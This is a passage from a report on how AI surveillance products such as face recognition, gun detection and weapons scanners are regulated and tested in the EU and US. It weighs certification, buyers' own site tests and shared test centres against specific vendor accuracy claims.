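None of these duties binds face recognition providers until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The European Parliament, in *AI Act* (2026), announced its approval of the changes in June 2026. The amending law came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the December 2027 date for stand-alone high-risk systems and gives August 2028 for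 AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one such standard was out. It covers how a company manages quality, so testers won't find a method for measuring detection rates in it.

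The Act also leaves out many products that vendors oversell. The Commission's summary of high-risk uses doesn't mention gun, intrusion or shoplifting detection. Some systems may count as high-risk for another reason, for instance as a safety component of a railway, but a gun detector in a school corridor probably wouldn't. A European school would then have to get the detector's accuracy figures through its contract.

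### Rules for American buyers

The rules US federal agencies must follow when buying AI don't bind school districts or local police, though a district could copy them. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and to monitor it afterwards. M-25-22, on purchasing, requires them to write contracts that avoid dependence on one vendor and let the agency keep evaluating performance. Blad reports that no federal agency tracks how many schools use AI weapons detection.

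Some states are considering requiring schools to buy weapons detection systems before anyone has settled how to test them. By late March 2026, Georgia's House had passed a bill to require the systems at public school entrances, and legislators in South Carolina and Rhode Island had proposed similar bills that had yet to reach a full vote, according to Blad. In 2025, a Tennessee legislator proposed grants for pilot projects. The Georgia bill's sponsor, Chuck Efstration, represents the district that includes Apalachee High School, where a shooting killed four people in September 2024. He called the bill "a really reasonable measure" that was worth the expense even if the systems have limitations.

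A mandate that every school have a detector by a certain date weakens a school's position in negotiations. The vendor knows that the school can't walk away, and if the school demands a 30-day trial, the vendor may just serve other schools first. Georgia's version is less favorable to AI companies than it could have been, because it would also let schools use ordinary metal detectors or handheld wands. State safety grants are meant to pay for the equipment, but a Cobb County official, whose district has 109 schools, told legislators that many districts had already committed theirs to contracts with school police. Those districts would find it hard to pay for testing as well.

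Funding rules can also favour a single company. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that Kansas legislators had approved up to $5 million in school grants for AI gun detection. To qualify, a product had to be patented, hold a SAFETY Act designation, be in use in at least 30 states and recognise at least 300 subclasses of firearm, among other conditions. Only ZeroEyes met them all, and it had promoted the criteria to legislators. Governor Laura Kelly removed the restrictive wording with a line-item veto.

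None of the four conditions measures how often the product misses a gun or raises a false alert. A product can be used in 30 states because it has good salespeople. A legislator who wants to exclude weak products could instead require a published detection rate and false alert rate, which any competitor could try to beat.

### Who should do the testing

Governments could require an independent body to certify each product before sale, leave each buyer to test its own installation, or fund shared public test centres where vendors submit their software, but each option has a different weakness.

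Only testing by each buyer covers the buyer's own cameras, but it is expensive for a small school. Suppose a site test takes a team of four 17 hours to stage events, plus 80 staff hours to plan the test and check alerts. At $50 an hour per person, it would cost about $7,400. That is roughly 0.2% of a year's licence fees for the district with 9,500 cameras, but more than a year's fees for a village school with ten cameras at $500 each per year.

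Having each district run its own test also wastes effort. Omnilert told Undark that its software runs in more than 600 schools across 50 districts. If each district tested once, they would spend about $370,000, much of it to learn the same facts about the same software. No single district is likely to have enough volunteers to measure differences between demographic groups.

Certification suits small buyers much better, because a school can check for a certificate in a minute. Its main weakness is that certificates go out of date. If a vendor updates its software every month and certification takes three months, the certified version is already three versions old when the certificate is issued. A regulator could require a new certificate for every update, but that would give vendors good reason to delay improvements. A certificate that shows only a pass, like South Korea's, also gives vendors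 little reason to do better than the minimum.

Vendors can game certification if they choose and pay the laboratory. Even without corruption, laboratories that pass more products will attract more customers. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the laboratory and collecting the fee from the vendor.

Shared test centres are closest to what NIST already does for face recognition. A centre can keep its footage secret, test every version that vendors submit and publish actual error rates instead of a pass or fail. The AI Act moves toward this by requiring the Commission to encourage benchmarks in cooperation with measurement institutes (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*). For gun detection, the centre would have to film thousands of staged events on ordinary security cameras. It would also have to refresh the footage regularly, because vendors that submit often enough can learn what kind of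 footage raises their score.

Taxpayers would have to pay for that. Weak vendors can also stay away from a voluntary centre, just as too few developers entered Britain's hardest i-LIDS evaluation. A state could discourage vendors from staying away by refusing to fund any product without a recent result, which would make the centre compulsory in practice without a formal certificate.

The table gives a judgement of which option would probably have exposed some of the claims vendors and police have made.

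| Claim | Certification | Buyer's own test | Shared test centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision: zero bias | Yes, with large enough groups | Unlikely | Yes |
| Facewatch: 99.87% "in live conditions" | Yes, if the certifier compares adverts with tests | Partly, by counting false alerts | Yes, if it uses shop footage |
| Evolv: detects all weapons, ignores harmless items | Yes | Yes | Yes, with real scanners |
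| ZeroEyes: zero false positives | Only if it includes the reviewers | Yes, if one occurs during the trial | Only if it includes the reviewers |
| ShotSpotter: 97% accurate | Yes, with staged shots and firecrackers | Yes, with the same | Partly, since streets differ |
| Omnilert: detection "before a shot is fired" | Only as a general promise | Yes, including gaps between cameras | Only as a general promise |
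| Sussex Police: "100 percent" accurate | No, because it described past alerts | Yes, with volunteers on the watchlist | Partly |

NIST's results contradicted IntelliVision's "zero bias" claim, but the company kept making it until the FTC acted. Someone therefore needs to compare a test centre's results with vendors' adverts. Buyers could do this themselves if the centre listed each vendor's current public claims beside the error rates it measured.

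Claims about bias need particular attention in gun detection. A ZeroEyes spokesperson told Undark that because the platform does no face recognition, "there is no risk of bias based on skin color or other personal characteristics", but the studies of pedestrian detectors showed that systems can be biased without face recognition. A shared centre could test the claim with several hundred actors, and every school considering the product could use the result.

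By contrast, no test centre could have found the gap between cameras at Antioch, because finding it required walking through the building.

### What vendors object to

Vendors have reasonable objections to this testing. The manufacturer in *Bridges* cited confidentiality, but an error rate doesn't reveal the source code or the training data. NIST has tested hundreds of face recognition algorithms without publishing how any of them works.

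A gun-detection company could also argue that published results would help an attacker. This is a good reason to withhold results for individual cameras, because an attacker could use them to find blind spots. But an overall detection rate would be almost no help in choosing which corridor to use.

Flock blamed Roseville's unusual camera positions for its misreads, and other vendors can fairly say that they don't control how a customer installs or maintains the equipment. The contract can address this by listing the cameras the vendor accepts and letting the vendor remove one from the warranty if the school moves it or lets the lens get dirty. The school then knows that the warranty doesn't cover that camera's area.

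The cost of testing falls hardest on small companies. A new vendor with a better detector may not be able to afford certification in several countries, so a costly scheme could protect the established companies whose claims prompted it. Free testing at a public test centre would avoid that. Vendors may also object that retesting delays urgent fixes, so a contract can let them install a security patch immediately and test it within 30 days.

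The industry doesn't oppose rules as such. In the Home Office's announcement, Sue Daley of the British technology trade body techUK said its members support "clear, consistent regulation" of face recognition. One demanding test that every buyer accepts may well be cheaper for a vendor than fifty different ones.

That favours testing the software once at a shared centre, including for differences between demographic groups. Each buyer would then need only a shorter site test of its cameras, false alerts and reviewers. A state that funds the equipment could also pay for the site test. Gwinnett County's schools, near Atlanta, are spending about $20 million on Evolv scanners, according to Undark. One per cent of that would pay for about 27 site tests at the $7,400 estimated above.
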